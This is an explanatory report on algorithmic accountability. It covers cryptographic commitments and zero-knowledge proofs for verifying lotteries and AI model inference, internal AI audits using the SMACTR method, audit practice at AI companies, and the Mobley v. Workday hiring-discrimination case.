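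If Paula has no valid colouring, at least one border is bad. On a map with 10 borders, each round has at least a 1 in 10 chance of catching her, so her chance of passing 100 rounds is at most 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. Mathematicians know how to turn a statement such as "this program, run on this data, gives this result" into a puzzle of the same kind. Practical systems use faster methods that don't require the prover and checker to interact, so the agency can publish a single proof for everyone to check.

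For a decision rule *f* and secret data *x*, the procedure is as follows:

1. The agency publishes C_f = Com(*f*, *k*_f) before it makes any decisions.
2. When it has the data, it publishes C_x = Com(*x*, *k*_x).
3. It announces the outcome *y* with a proof π that C_f contains a rule *f*, that C_x contains data *x*, and that *y* = *f*(*x*).
4. Anyone can check π using only C_f, C_x and *y*.
5. If someone challenges the outcome, a court or other oversight body can order the agency to hand over *f*, *x* and the keys, and can check them against the published commitments.

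If every decision comes with a proof that refers to the same commitment C_f, the public knows that the agency used one rule for all of them. If the outcome *y* is private, the agency can publish a commitment to it as well.

A lottery also needs randomness that outsiders can check. Kroll and colleagues propose that the program calculate all its random choices from one recorded number, the *seed*, so that the same seed always gives the same winners. Several parties should contribute to the seed so that no one can rig the draw by choosing it alone.

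### A lottery with five applicants

Suppose Ana, Bilal, Chen, Dina and Emeka apply for one visa. Each writes a secret digit from 0 to 4 on the application form. The agency and an independent charity each choose a secret digit too. The program numbers the forms from 0 to 4 in order of arrival, adds up all seven digits, divides the sum by 5 and takes the remainder. The applicant whose form has that number wins.

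Before applications open, the agency publishes commitments to its program and to its digit, 3, and the charity publishes a commitment to its digit, 4. The applicants then send their forms with the digits 2, 0, 4, 1 and 3. The agency publishes a separate commitment to each form and gives each applicant the key to their own.

The agency and the charity now open their digits. The total is 3 + 4 + 2 + 0 + 4 + 1 + 3 = 17, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5, so form 2, Chen's, wins. The public cannot do this sum because the applicants' digits are still secret. The agency therefore publishes the result, "form 2", with a zero-knowledge proof that the committed program gives this result for the committed forms and the two opened digits.

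Suppose an official at the agency would rather give the visa to Dina, whose form is number 3.

| What the agency tries | What happens |
|---|---|
| Rewriting the program after reading the forms | The new program doesn't match the commitment, so the agency cannot produce a valid proof |
| Changing its own digit from 3 to 4 | The new digit doesn't match the commitment from before applications opened |
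| Changing the digit on Ana's form, or throwing the form away | Ana's copy and key match none of the published commitments |
| Announcing form 3 anyway | The agency cannot produce a valid proof for that result |
| Running the program again and again | Form 2 wins every time |
| Refusing to open its digit | Everyone sees the refusal, and a court can assume the worst |
| Inventing an applicant | Nothing exposes it |

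The procedure doesn't rule out the last kind of cheating, which is inventing an applicant. If Emeka doesn't exist, the agency has a one in five chance of winning a visa that it can give to anyone. It can't improve those odds through its choice of Emeka's digit, because it doesn't know the charity's digit when it commits to the forms. Kroll and colleagues admit in a footnote that proving there are no extra entries is difficult, and refer to research on secure voting, where invented voters pose the same problem.

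### The proof would have passed the faulty draw

Suppose the program in the toy lottery has an error like the one in 2011, so that it ignores the digits and always picks form 0, and Ana wins. The agency publishes a proof that its program picked form 0, and the proof is valid because the program did pick it. Similarly, the State Department could have rigorously proved that it had run its faulty program on all the 2012 entries.

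Other parts of the proposal might have caught the error. Kroll and colleagues want an oversight body to check that the committed code carries out the policy in the statute. Because the seed is recorded, a simple test is to run the program twice with different seeds. The faulty program would have picked the same winners both times.

It would also have helped to make the department commit to its software before entries opened. The department chose the new program in November 2010, when the entry period was over or almost over. Before entries opened, it would have committed to the old statistics package, which worked, and it could not then have switched programs without the public finding out.

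Applicants uncovered the error when they noticed the odd pattern of dates. They needed to see the results but not the code. An agency that publishes only commitments and proofs might give applicants less information for spotting such errors.

### Who judges the rule and the data

A bank could prove that it applied its cut-off score of 600 to every loan applicant, including one whose file contains another person's debt. The commitment shows only that nobody changed the file after the bank sealed it, not that its contents were correct. The proof also doesn't show that 600 is a sensible or lawful cut-off. Kroll and colleagues accept these limits and distinguish whether a rule is justified from whether an agency followed it.

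Kroll and colleagues answer that courts and other oversight bodies have to judge the rule, and that the technical tools give them reliable evidence. Programmers tend to want a complete specification in advance, but legislators rarely provide one, because they cannot agree on the details or cannot foresee every case. In the American system, courts fill the gaps later as disputes come up. Kroll and colleagues therefore advise programmers to build systems that a court can review afterwards, and legislators to leave fewer gaps, since otherwise an unelected programmer may fill them for everyone at once.

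The proof can cover some questions of fairness. A lender could prove that reversing an applicant's gender would not have changed her credit score. But the score might still depend on something that varies with gender, such as time spent in previous jobs, and someone has to decide whether that is acceptable. Kroll and colleagues recommend settling such questions before the system runs, partly for legal reasons. In *Ricci v. DeStefano*, the US Supreme Court ruled against the city of New Haven for discarding a firefighters' promotion test after seeing that pass rates differed by race. An agency that corrects an algorithm's results afterwards could face the same objection.

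The case for this division of labour is strongest when the rule is public, as it is for the visa lottery. If the rule is secret, the public can verify that the agency followed it but has to rely on an oversight body to judge whether the rule is good. Judges are usually poor at evaluating software, so Kroll and colleagues suggest that courts appoint technical experts. Courts would also have to accept the cryptography as evidence, which could take years, as it did with DNA testing.

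Some secret procedures, though, would realistically get almost no public scrutiny otherwise. Frankle, Park and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes*, applied the same tools to electronic surveillance orders, which US courts often keep sealed. In their design, judges, police and technology companies publish commitments to what they did, prove that their actions were consistent with one another, and jointly calculate statistics without pooling their records. They found the method efficient enough for the whole federal court system.

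An agency can also skip the procedure altogether. *Green card update* (Rahman, 2026) reports that the State Department did not open registration for the 2027 visa lottery. A district court ordered it to open registration in October 2026, but an appeals court suspended the order on October 29, mainly because the lottery statute probably did not protect the law firm that had sued. A would-be entrant filed a new suit on November 1.

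### Proofs about AI models

Many US jurisdictions allow only certified software in voting machines, but Kroll and colleagues note that officials have often installed newer, uncertified versions under pressure to fix bugs or add features. A bank could likewise have an auditor approve one credit-scoring model and then use another. In *zkGPT* (2025), Qu, Sun and colleagues worry that companies selling access to a large language model may secretly use a smaller, cheaper one.

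Proofs can address this in much the same way as in the lottery. The company publishes a commitment to the model's *weights*, the numbers it learned in training. With each answer *y* to a prompt *x*, the company supplies a proof that *y* = F(*W*, *x*, *r*), where *W* is the committed weights and *r* is a random seed the company did not choose. An auditor who tested the committed model can then tell whether the company is still using it.

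The main obstacle has been computing time, because the proof has to cover every step of a very large calculation. Qu and colleagues' system takes about 22 seconds on an ordinary processor to produce a proof for GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. In *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), a different system took 104 seconds for the smallest version of GPT-2 and 526 seconds for a larger one, with only 16 tokens (words or pieces of words) of text.

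Recent systems handle far larger models. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) proved the computation behind 4,096 tokens of text from Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion weights, in 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor, at a cost of about 6.4 cents at public prices. Producing the proof still takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. The proof is about 135 megabytes, and a single processor core can check it in 19 seconds.

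Sable has two other drawbacks. A proof requires one exact answer, but language models normally use rounded decimal arithmetic, whose results can vary slightly with the hardware and workload. The company therefore has to serve a whole-number version of the model, and Solberg's version matched the original's most likely next token only 86.3 percent of the time. The proofs also aren't zero-knowledge, and about 19,000 of them would reveal the weights. For now, Sable suits auditors of models whose weights are already public.

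Solberg also describes FlashProve, a system from the AI developer Anthropic that does hide the weights. It works on Llama 4 Maverick, which has about 400 billion weights but uses only 16 billion for each token. FlashProve's proofs are about 19 megabytes per request, but by default a proof covers only one token of the answer. FlashProve does not check the random sampling that varies a model's wording, and a company could cut an answer short without the proof failing.

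A faster approach is to check only part of the calculation. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the company commits to the whole calculation and then reveals the values along a path through the network. The commitment takes about 6 milliseconds, while zkLLM, a full zero-knowledge system from 2024, took 388 seconds for a model with 7 billion weights. But the faster method discloses some of the weights, and a partial check can miss cheating elsewhere in the calculation.

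All of these proofs concern a finished model and don't show how the company trained it. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) addresses training, using models with 0.125 to 13 billion weights. Proving one 512-token challenge took 16 to 131 seconds, depending on the model's size, and committing to the weights of the largest model took about another half hour.

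## Auditing from the inside: the SMACTR method applied to a smile detector

A cryptographic proof can show that a company still uses the model its auditors tested, but someone has to test the model first. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) argues that a company's own staff should test a product while they can still change or cancel it. The paper's method, SMACTR, is named after its five stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. Eight of the nine researchers worked at Google, and the ninth, Raji, was a fellow at the Partnership on AI, whose partners include Google.

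Outside auditors usually test a system after its release, when it may already have harmed people. They can study its outputs, but companies often protect the training data and earlier versions of the model as trade secrets. Developers have this access, but they struggle to foresee harm before release and often cannot trace a problem to its source afterwards.

An AI product can pass every engineering test and still break its maker's promises about fairness, just as a power plant can run reliably while polluting its surroundings. An internal audit therefore checks the product against the company's declared ethical standards, such as its published AI principles. Raji and colleagues acknowledge the criticism that such principles are vague, but use them because no universal standard exists. They expect the work to be "boring, slow, meticulous and methodical", unlike most AI development.

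### Methods from older industries

Aerospace engineers practise *traceability*: they link each part of a design to the requirement it serves and to the source of that requirement, so if a part fails, they can find out why it is there. Tracing is harder in machine learning, because engineers often cannot say where a large dataset came from or which of a model's weights serve a given requirement.

Aerospace companies also use *failure modes and effects analysis* (FMEA), in which a team lists the ways a product could fail and works out the consequences of each before any failure happens. Raji and colleagues knew of no one who had used it to study ethical risks in large-scale AI products.

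US law requires medical device makers to document every stage of design and keep the evidence in a *design history file*. How much they must do depends on the product's intended use. A tongue depressor is a medical device in the lowest risk class, but the same wooden stick in a frozen dessert is not a medical device. The same distinction should apply to an algorithm that can find either cats in photographs or tumours in scans.

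In the 1950s, financial auditors worked "around the computer", relying on manual procedures even as companies automated their accounts. After a fraud scandal at the Equity Funding Corporation and a new anti-corruption law in the 1970s, companies built *internal controls* into their accounting systems. These are routine safeguards, such as requiring a second person to approve a payment. Auditors then had to examine the systems directly. A company's internal financial auditors typically have unrestricted access to its records and staff, and SMACTR depends on similar access.

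### Who writes what

An "artifact" in SMACTR is any document that the audit produces or collects.

| Stage | From the auditors | From the engineers and product team | Joint work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Ethical review of the intended use, social impact assessment | Product requirements, statement of AI principles | |
| Mapping | Map of the people involved, system overview, interview records | Existing design documents | FMEA |
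| Artifact collection | Checklist of required documents | Model cards, datasheets | |
| Testing | Results of adversarial tests, ethical risk chart | | |
| Reflection | Final risk analysis, summary report | | Plan for fixing problems |

All of this goes into an algorithmic design history file, so that someone can later reconstruct the main decisions. The file resembles the records that Cobbe and colleagues want for reviewability, but the audit team also has to judge its contents.

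### The photo booth

Raji and colleagues illustrate the method with an invented consultancy that has five AI principles: transparency, fairness, safety, accountability and privacy. One client, Happy-Go-Lucky, Inc., wants photo booths that take a picture when the customer smiles.

During *scoping*, the auditors establish what the product is for and whom it might affect, and they hardly touch the software. The worst outcome they can foresee is that some customers will be left out or disappointed. An internal ethics board then reviews the plan. Raji and colleagues want the board to include independent experts and people from marginalised groups, because developers may not notice their own assumptions.

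During *mapping*, the auditors record who is responsible for each part of the project and interview the engineers. The interviews can reveal decisions that each looked sensible to the person who made them but can cause trouble in combination. The auditors also begin the FMEA and find that the booth could fail people with autism, who may express emotion differently, and people from cultures where smiling for a photograph is less common.

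Engineers commonly score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, then multiply the three scores to get a priority number. The scores in this table are illustrative and do not come from the paper. The last row is about the consultancy's other fictional client, which wants a tool for screening reports of child abuse.

| Failure | Effect | Severity | Likelihood | Difficulty of detection | Priority |
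|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Booth misses an unusual smile | Customer gets no photo | 5 | 6 | 7 | 210 |
| Booth fires when an older man isn't smiling | Customer gets a bad photo | 2 | 5 | 2 | 20 |
| Booth stores faces without consent | Breach of privacy | 8 | 3 | 6 | 144 |
| Client uses the detector to judge moods | False conclusions about people | 7 | 2 | 8 | 112 |
| Screening tool rates a dangerous home as safe | Child is injured or killed | 10 | 2 | 9 | 180 |

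The missed smile gets a high score for difficulty of detection because a customer who gets no photo may walk away without telling the company. Adding an ordinary button to the booth would cut the severity from 5 to perhaps 2 and the priority number from 210 to 84.

A weakness of the arithmetic is that a low likelihood can offset even the highest severity, so the table ranks a missed smile above a child's death. A sensible team would treat any failure with a severity of 9 or 10 as urgent, whatever its total.

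At the *artifact collection* stage, the auditors check that the engineers have supplied the required documents. If some are missing, the auditors may be able to make the engineers write them, or may write them themselves. The two most important documents for the booth are the datasheet for its training data and the *model card*, a short summary of what a model is for, how its makers tested it and how well it works for different groups of people. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), by Mitchell and others, introduced the idea and included a card for a real smile detector, which Raji and colleagues reuse.

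The developers trained the detector on CelebA, a public collection of celebrity photographs. Its datasheet shows a fairly even balance of the sexes, with 58 percent women and 42 percent men, but only 22 percent of the people are over 46. About 86 percent have lighter skin and 14 percent have darker skin.

According to the model card, the detector's overall error rates are between 4 and 14 percent, but errors are more common for some groups. An unusually large share of the older men it marked as smiling were not smiling, so the booth would photograph them too early. The detector also missed more of men's real smiles than women's, so the booth might not photograph those men at all. Nobody had measured its errors by race or skin type.

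The card recommends the detector particularly for younger audiences, though a booth at a wedding would have to work for older guests too. It also warns against using the detector to judge emotion, because the people who labelled the photographs recorded only how the faces looked. The auditors therefore note a risk that the client will treat a smile as proof of happiness.

During *testing*, the auditors try to make the system fail, using the FMEA to decide where to look. For the smile detector, they might make small changes to a photograph to find out which ones cause errors. They then rate each risk as high, mid or low, judging its likelihood from the tests and its severity from the impact assessment and interviews. For the booth, they find a risk to fairness, because the detector works less well for some groups, and a risk to privacy, because a face can identify a person.

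In the *reflection* stage, auditors and engineers agree on what to change. They could retrain the detector with more pictures of under-represented people. They could treat a smile only as a good pose for a photograph and make no claim about emotion. They could also leave the booth's automatic trigger off until the customer agrees to use it, and tell customers how the booth stores images of their faces. With these changes, the consultancy could approve the booth.

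### When a mistake can break up a family

The same five stages lead to a different answer for the child-abuse screening tool. A false alarm adds work for overstretched staff and could separate a family that would have recovered, while a missed case could leave a child injured or dead. The auditors test the tool on varied family profiles to see whether it has learned to associate risk with race or poverty. They must also consider the privacy of children's records. Raji and colleagues conclude that the consultancy might delay or cancel the project, partly because its staff may not be able to make the necessary fixes.

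The audit should at least record how the client weighs false alarms against missed cases. But Raji and colleagues don't say how close the error rates for different groups must be for a product to be acceptable, or how a company should decide which products to audit.

Both clients are fictional, so the paper shows how an audit would proceed, but not that it would work. It doesn't compare products that went through SMACTR with products that didn't, or count the faults found with it.

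### Auditors on the payroll

Raji and colleagues concede that internal auditors share an interest with the organisation they examine, and that an audit can turn into reputation management. Their main safeguard is a fixed procedure that everyone can see the auditors following. They cite surveys of tax compliance in which companies took audits more seriously when the auditors used an established method. But a procedure does little to protect an auditor whose findings annoy a senior manager. SMACTR's auditors report mainly to the company's leaders and product teams, and can recommend cancelling a product but cannot order it.

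Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who helped write the paper, jointly led Google's Ethical AI team. Both left Google in disputed circumstances within 13 months of the paper's presentation in January 2020.

Gebru's dispute was over a research paper on the risks of large language models. In an email to colleagues, printed in Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*, she wrote that she had sent the paper to more than 30 researchers for comment and told the public relations and policy staff about it in advance. Her manager's manager then told her to retract it. She said the objections were in a confidential document that her manager could read to her, and that she was not allowed to know who had contributed to it.

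Jeff Dean, the head of Google's research division, gave staff a different account, which Platformer also printed. He wrote that the team had shared the paper a day before its deadline, although reviewers needed two weeks, and had submitted it without waiting for their comments. He said the reviewers then found that it ignored research on more efficient models and on ways to reduce bias. According to Dean, Gebru said she would leave unless Google met several conditions, including naming everyone managers had consulted, and Google accepted her resignation.

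Gebru said she had offered to resign after a transition period if Google would not address her concerns, Fortune (2020) reported. The company instead ended her employment immediately, citing her email to colleagues.

Google fired Mitchell on February 19, 2021. According to Kahn's *Google fires another co-lead of its A.I. ethics research group* (2021), she had used automated software to search emails for evidence of discrimination against Gebru. In a statement quoted in Axios' *Google fires another AI ethics leader* (2021), Google accused her of several violations of its conduct and security policies, including removing confidential documents and other employees' private data. That day the company also announced internally that it had finished investigating Gebru's departure. It did not release the findings, but Kahn reports that the head of research acknowledged the matter "should have been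 handled with more sensitivity".

Neither dispute arose from a SMACTR audit, and the public record does not establish whether Google retaliated against either woman. Still, the argument over Gebru's paper shows how much control an employer has over its internal critics. Google decided whether the paper met its standards, withheld the reviewers' names from her and did not publish the findings of its later inquiry. An internal auditor who found a problem with a product would depend on the same employer.

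Other industries have tried to reduce this dependence. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes arrangements in which the head of internal audit reports directly to the board. The auditors work separately from the product and safety teams, and their rewards don't depend on a launch. Staff who move into auditing wait before examining anything they helped to build. The auditors are still insiders, but product managers have less power over them.

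A company can also hire outsiders to do its internal audits. They may look more independent, but they know less about how the company really works, it has to share its secrets with them, and they may want to sell it consulting services. Gomez and colleagues favour keeping a chief auditor on staff who brings in outside specialists when necessary. Choosing and paying those specialists creates further conflicts of interest, as large online platforms in the EU have found.

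### What insiders can give outsiders

Raji and colleagues want internal audits to complement outside ones, not replace them. They argue that an internal audit can do this by producing documents that third parties can use. For example, an outsider who knew that CelebA contained few older people would know to test the photo booth on older people.

*A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) examined the social network's recommendation system without inside help, using only the part of the code that was available. The researchers kept a list of places where they could go no further without undisclosed settings or help from X's engineers. The mapping and artifact collection stages of SMACTR are supposed to supply that kind of information.

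However, a company may keep its internal audit to itself or publish only the flattering parts. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* says that a card's reliability depends on the people who write it, and recommends outside audits as a further check. It also stresses that developers need to update the card with every release, because a model's performance can change between versions. An early version of a toxic-comment detector, for instance, worked badly on text containing words such as "gay", and a later version did much better. But according to work cited in *Access Denied* (2025), a study of auditors' access to data, few developers have adopted documents such as model cards, even though researchers often refer to them.

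Record-keeping can have mixed effects. Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues (2025), in *Accountability Capture*, surveyed 100 practitioners and found that record-keeping was widespread, with tensions between internal and external demands and evidence that some employees resisted it. They argue that it changes how people work, because staff adapt to the system and may try to evade it. For example, an engineer who expects an auditor to read the meeting notes may leave out the awkward parts.

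### Internal audit at AI companies now

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is the main international standard in this area. It covers an organisation's *AI management system*, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines that govern how it develops and uses AI. According to ISMS.online, a compliance vendor, Clause 9.2 requires internal audits at planned intervals. Auditors must check whether the system meets the standard and the organisation's own requirements, and whether staff follow it. iTeh Standards' catalogue entry for the standard, *Information technology*, also lists impact assessments, management reviews and corrective action.

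Organisations that want a certificate must follow the standard's main clauses, as IAPP's *ISO standard offers AI Management System template* explains. An outside certifier then audits them. The certifier can itself seek accreditation, which involves another organisation reviewing its methods and watching it conduct an audit. The accreditor repeats this every year, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group.

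The standard makes internal audit a regular part of a company's work, which SMACTR does not do by itself. But the certificate covers a company's management system, not the performance of a particular model. The photo-booth company could assess the impact of its detector, record that it works badly for older men, follow its procedure for accepting the risk and still conform. Gomez and colleagues give a similar warning about governance audits, using the example of the credit bureau Equifax. It had written risk registers and incident policies but left known security flaws unrepaired, and attackers exploited them in 2017.

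Gomez and colleagues distinguish between audits of models, of the systems around them, and of company governance. Model audits give the most direct evidence about dangerous abilities, but their findings go out of date fastest. Most industries audit high-risk areas once a year, but major AI models have come out roughly every 110 days, so an annual audit would cover about one release in three. Governance changes more slowly, so an annual audit suits it better.

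Leading AI developers have had outsiders test particular models and have obtained security certificates. But Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that anyone was checking these companies' overall governance or their compliance with their own safety frameworks, which set out how they promise to handle severe risks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also describes outside assessments of compliance as limited, partly because little information is public and no standard audit exists.

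The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks its signatories to appoint someone, such as a head of internal audit, to assure the board that their risk processes are adequate. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, compared safety frameworks and found that few came close to this. Anthropic and OpenAI provided for audits of their security controls. Google DeepMind mentioned auditing only as an example of a safeguard, and Meta and xAI did not mention it. The institute found no published framework for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud.

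By the summer of 2026 several companies had published fuller frameworks. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) credits Anthropic with commitments to third-party audits but finds that frameworks sometimes still lack genuinely independent audits. It recommends that Meta create a way to audit its framework and that Google DeepMind establish an independent audit. The institute could not tell which internal body at Google DeepMind, if any, could stop a release without the executives' agreement.

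## Mobley v. Workday: who answers when one company's software screens another's applicants

An internal audit covers what one company builds, but another company often uses the product. Workday, a California company, sells software that employers use to collect and sort job applications. In February 2023 Derek Mobley sued Workday for discrimination, but not the employers that had turned him down. The case, *Mobley v. Workday*, tests whether a software vendor is legally responsible for discrimination against its customers' applicants. As of early December 2026, no court had found that Workday's software discriminated against anyone.

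### What Mobley alleges

The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) summarises the complaint of Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. Since 2017 he had applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening tools, and every application failed. One was for a position at Hewlett Packard that closely matched the work he was already doing there as a contractor. He applied to the insurer Unum at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection within the hour.

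Mobley's résumé listed a degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black men's college, and his graduation year, 1995. Software could have inferred his race and approximate age from these details. Many employers also required a Workday-branded assessment or personality test, and he argues that people with depression tend to do worse on these tests.

Mobley's main claim is *disparate impact*, meaning that a neutral-looking practice disproportionately harms a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it. He has to show a significant disparity, identify a practice and prove that the practice caused the disparity. He also alleged intentional discrimination, but Judge Rita Lin dismissed that claim because being aware of a harmful effect is not the same as intending it.

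Mobley's hundred rejections are a good reason to investigate, but most applications fail, and it would take a comparison across many applicants to show whether race, age or disability made the difference. BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reports the plaintiffs' claim that employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, or about one offer for every 13 applications. If every application had that chance, roughly 1 in 2,700 people who applied 100 times would be rejected every time. If the chance were only 2 percent, 13 percent of them would be.

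### The vendor as the employer's agent

Federal discrimination law applies to employers and employment agencies, and Workday said it was neither. According to Clearinghouse's case history, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, Judge Lin dismissed Mobley's first complaint in January 2024 but let him amend it. In the amended complaint, he argued that Workday was an employment agency, an agent of employers, or an indirect employer.

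On July 12, 2024, Judge Lin rejected the first theory, that Workday was an employment agency, because such agencies find workers for employers and Mobley had found the vacancies himself. But the statutes define an "employer" to include "any agent" of one. She held that a vendor can be liable as an agent if employers have delegated to it a task they would traditionally do themselves, such as rejecting applicants. That was enough for the case to continue, so she did not rule on the third theory.

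Workday argued that the word "agent" only makes employers liable for what their agents do. At the hearing, Judge Lin asked its lawyer about a hypothetical vendor that knowingly sells a tool that screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college, to employers who don't know it does this. The lawyer accepted that an employer would have to know about the screening to be liable for intentional discrimination, so without agency liability it seemed that nobody would be liable.

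She also relied on an older pension case, in which an appeals court held an outside administrator liable for using mortality tables that led to higher payments for men. She wrote that under Workday's argument, the administrator could have escaped liability by selling the employer an automated system that did the same calculations.

The ruling treats a software vendor as the employer's agent only if its software takes part in the decision. If an employer sorts applicants by birthdate in a spreadsheet and discards everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker is not the employer's agent, and neither is the email provider that delivers the rejections. Whether Workday's software takes part in the decision is a question of fact, and at this stage Judge Lin had to assume that Mobley's allegations were true.

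The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces these laws, had supported Mobley. It cited its own AI guidance, which it later deleted, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025).

### From one applicant to thousands

On May 16, 2025, Judge Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California allowed the age claim to go forward as a collective action, which other applicants over 40 can choose to join. She explained in the *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) that the applicants shared one central question, whether Workday's AI recommendation system disadvantaged people over 40. The standard at this stage is low, and meeting it only means that potential members receive notice of the case.

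Workday objected that employers using its software had rejected 1.1 billion applications during the period, so hundreds of millions of people might try to join. Judge Lin answered that the scale of the alleged discrimination was no reason to keep people from hearing about the case. She also limited membership to applicants whom Workday's AI had "scored, sorted, ranked, or screened" without recommending them. One feature, Candidate Skills Match, compares an applicant's skills with the job posting and rates the match as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". She left the two sides to work out which ratings count as a recommendation.

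In July 2025 Judge Lin extended the collective to applicants screened with features from HiredScore, which Workday had bought the year before. HR Dive reported that Workday then had to give an administrator a list of employers, although Lin acknowledged that disclosing its general customer list could harm Workday. More than 15,000 people have since joined the collective.

Several rulings in 2026 also went against Workday. In March Judge Lin held that the federal age discrimination law protects job applicants as well as employees, and in July she refused to let the company appeal that point immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. In June she allowed claims under California law, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood describe in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. That law makes an agent directly liable for its own part in discrimination,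 so the plaintiffs do not first have to prove a case against each employer.

In September the plaintiffs asked Judge Lin to certify nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability discrimination. People do not have to sign up for a class action to be included, so the classes could be far larger than the collective. She will hear arguments on March 9, 2027. So far she has ruled on which laws apply and, provisionally, on who may sue together. She has not yet ruled on whether the software is biased.

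### Workday's defence

In two filings on November 10, 2026, which Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises, Workday opposed the proposed classes and asked Judge Lin to break up the age collective. It calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". More than 11,500 organisations use its software, and each decides which features to turn on, how to configure them and whom to reject. On this account, Workday is much closer to the spreadsheet maker than to the pension administrator, and a court would have to judge separately for each job whether it acted as an agent.

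The case concerns three features: Candidate Skills Match; Spotlight, which measures how well an application fits a vacancy; and Fetch, which finds past applicants for recruiters. Workday points out that two companies built them and trained them on different data. A fault in one would therefore be weak evidence of a fault in the others.

Workday's strongest argument is probably about causation. In their statements, the plaintiffs describe being rejected or ignored by the 112 employers that had turned on a challenged feature, and also by nearly 500 that had not. If applicants did just as badly without the AI, it is hard to show that the AI caused their rejections. The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age and declined to give an opinion on causation. Workday adds that for the great majority of people who joined the collective, there is no evidence that its AI ever scored them.

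Similar outcomes across employers in these statements are weak evidence, though, because most applications end in rejection or silence anyway. A better test would compare similarly qualified older and younger applicants, with the features on and off. Workday says the expert did not analyse age because the data obtained for the lawsuit contained no ages.

The plaintiffs have struggled to get better data. On May 29, 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler, who handles disputes over evidence in the case, refused to make Workday produce its customers' applicant data. Under Workday's standard contract, the customer owns that data (CDF Labor Law, 2026). The contract has an exception that lets Workday hand over data under a court order, but Judge Beeler held that this did not give Workday control of the data, because Workday had no right to demand it at any time. A year earlier, Judge Lin had pointed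 to the same exception when she concluded that Workday could probably get the data it needed to notify applicants.

The plaintiffs had also subpoenaed third parties. Some of them told the plaintiffs to ask Workday, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*.

Workday says that its technology considers only job qualifications and that the company tests its products rigorously (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). Considering only qualifications does not rule out disparate impact, because a qualification can vary with age or disability. The results of Workday's bias tests might rebut a claim of disparate impact, but Judge Beeler ruled that attorney-client privilege protects them because Workday's lawyers had selected the data and the purpose was legal advice. Publishing a fact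 sheet that mentioned the tests did not waive the privilege.

Judge Beeler ordered Workday to produce its equal-employment filings about its workforce because the company uses the same tools in its own hiring. The filings may indicate what Workday knew about possible disparities, but they cannot replace results from its customers.

### Why each company sees so little

*Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, by Cobbe and colleagues, helps explain how evidence ends up scattered like this. An algorithmic supply chain is a set of organisations that each contribute something to a working system and are linked by the data that flows between them. Most proposals for accountability look at one organisation at a time, which misses problems that arise between them. The paper identifies four features of these chains:

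- **Different organisations build, deploy and use the system, and they depend on one another.** Some universities, for instance, bought exam-monitoring software that was built on Amazon's facial recognition service. If a service like that works badly on some faces, every product built on it has the same problem.
- **The participants and data flows keep changing.** One service may detect a face in a video and pass it to another company's service to identify the person, so the companies involved can vary from one use to the next.
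- **The largest providers operate at many points in the chain.** Amazon, Microsoft and Google develop AI, own the data centres it runs on and sell products directly to users.
- **The chains increasingly depend on a few companies.** Even a firm that trains its own model will often rent computing power from one of those three.

Each participant in the chain has an *accountability horizon*, a point beyond which it cannot see. It generally knows the companies it deals with directly, and perhaps the ones they deal with, but often nothing further. This is a serious problem for risk assessments, which require knowing both how a model works and how people use it. Developers usually don't know how people use their model and their customers don't know how it works, so perhaps nobody can do the assessment properly.

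Contracts make the problem worse. A large provider doesn't depend much on any one customer, but a customer may have built its whole product on the provider's service. The provider can insist on standard terms that disclaim liability for whatever happens through the service and allow the provider to change or withdraw it at any time. Because the software runs on the provider's machines, the provider keeps control after the sale, yet the contract leaves much of the legal risk with the customer.

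A contract can also limit access for good reasons. Workday's contract bars the company from looking at applicants' confidential data, a protection most applicants would presumably want. But the same term now makes it harder for applicants to find out whether the software treated them fairly.

### Following one application down the chain

Suppose a hiring vendor builds a scoring tool on another company's AI model and runs it on rented cloud servers. An applicant has spent eight months out of work for cancer treatment. The model has learned to treat gaps in employment as a weakness, so the tool gives her a low score, and the employer interviews only high scorers. One of the plaintiffs who joined Mobley similarly alleges that hiring tools can treat signs of medical leave as a reason to screen people out.

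The last column applies Judge Lin's reasoning to US federal law. Other courts may disagree with her, and no court has yet applied her reasoning to a whole chain.

| | What it knows | What it controls | Could the applicant sue it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud host | Who rents its servers, but probably not what for | The servers | Probably not, since like the email provider it takes no part in the decision |
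| Model developer | How it trained and tested the model, but not which jobs the tool screens for | The model and its updates | Unclear, since the employer delegated nothing to it directly |
| Hiring vendor | How the tool calculates a score, but perhaps not whom the employer hired | The scoring method and the features on offer | Yes, as the employer's agent, if the tool takes part in the decision |
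| Employer | The job, the applicants and whom it hired, but not why the score was low | Whether to use the tool, the cut-off and the final choice | Yes, as the employer |
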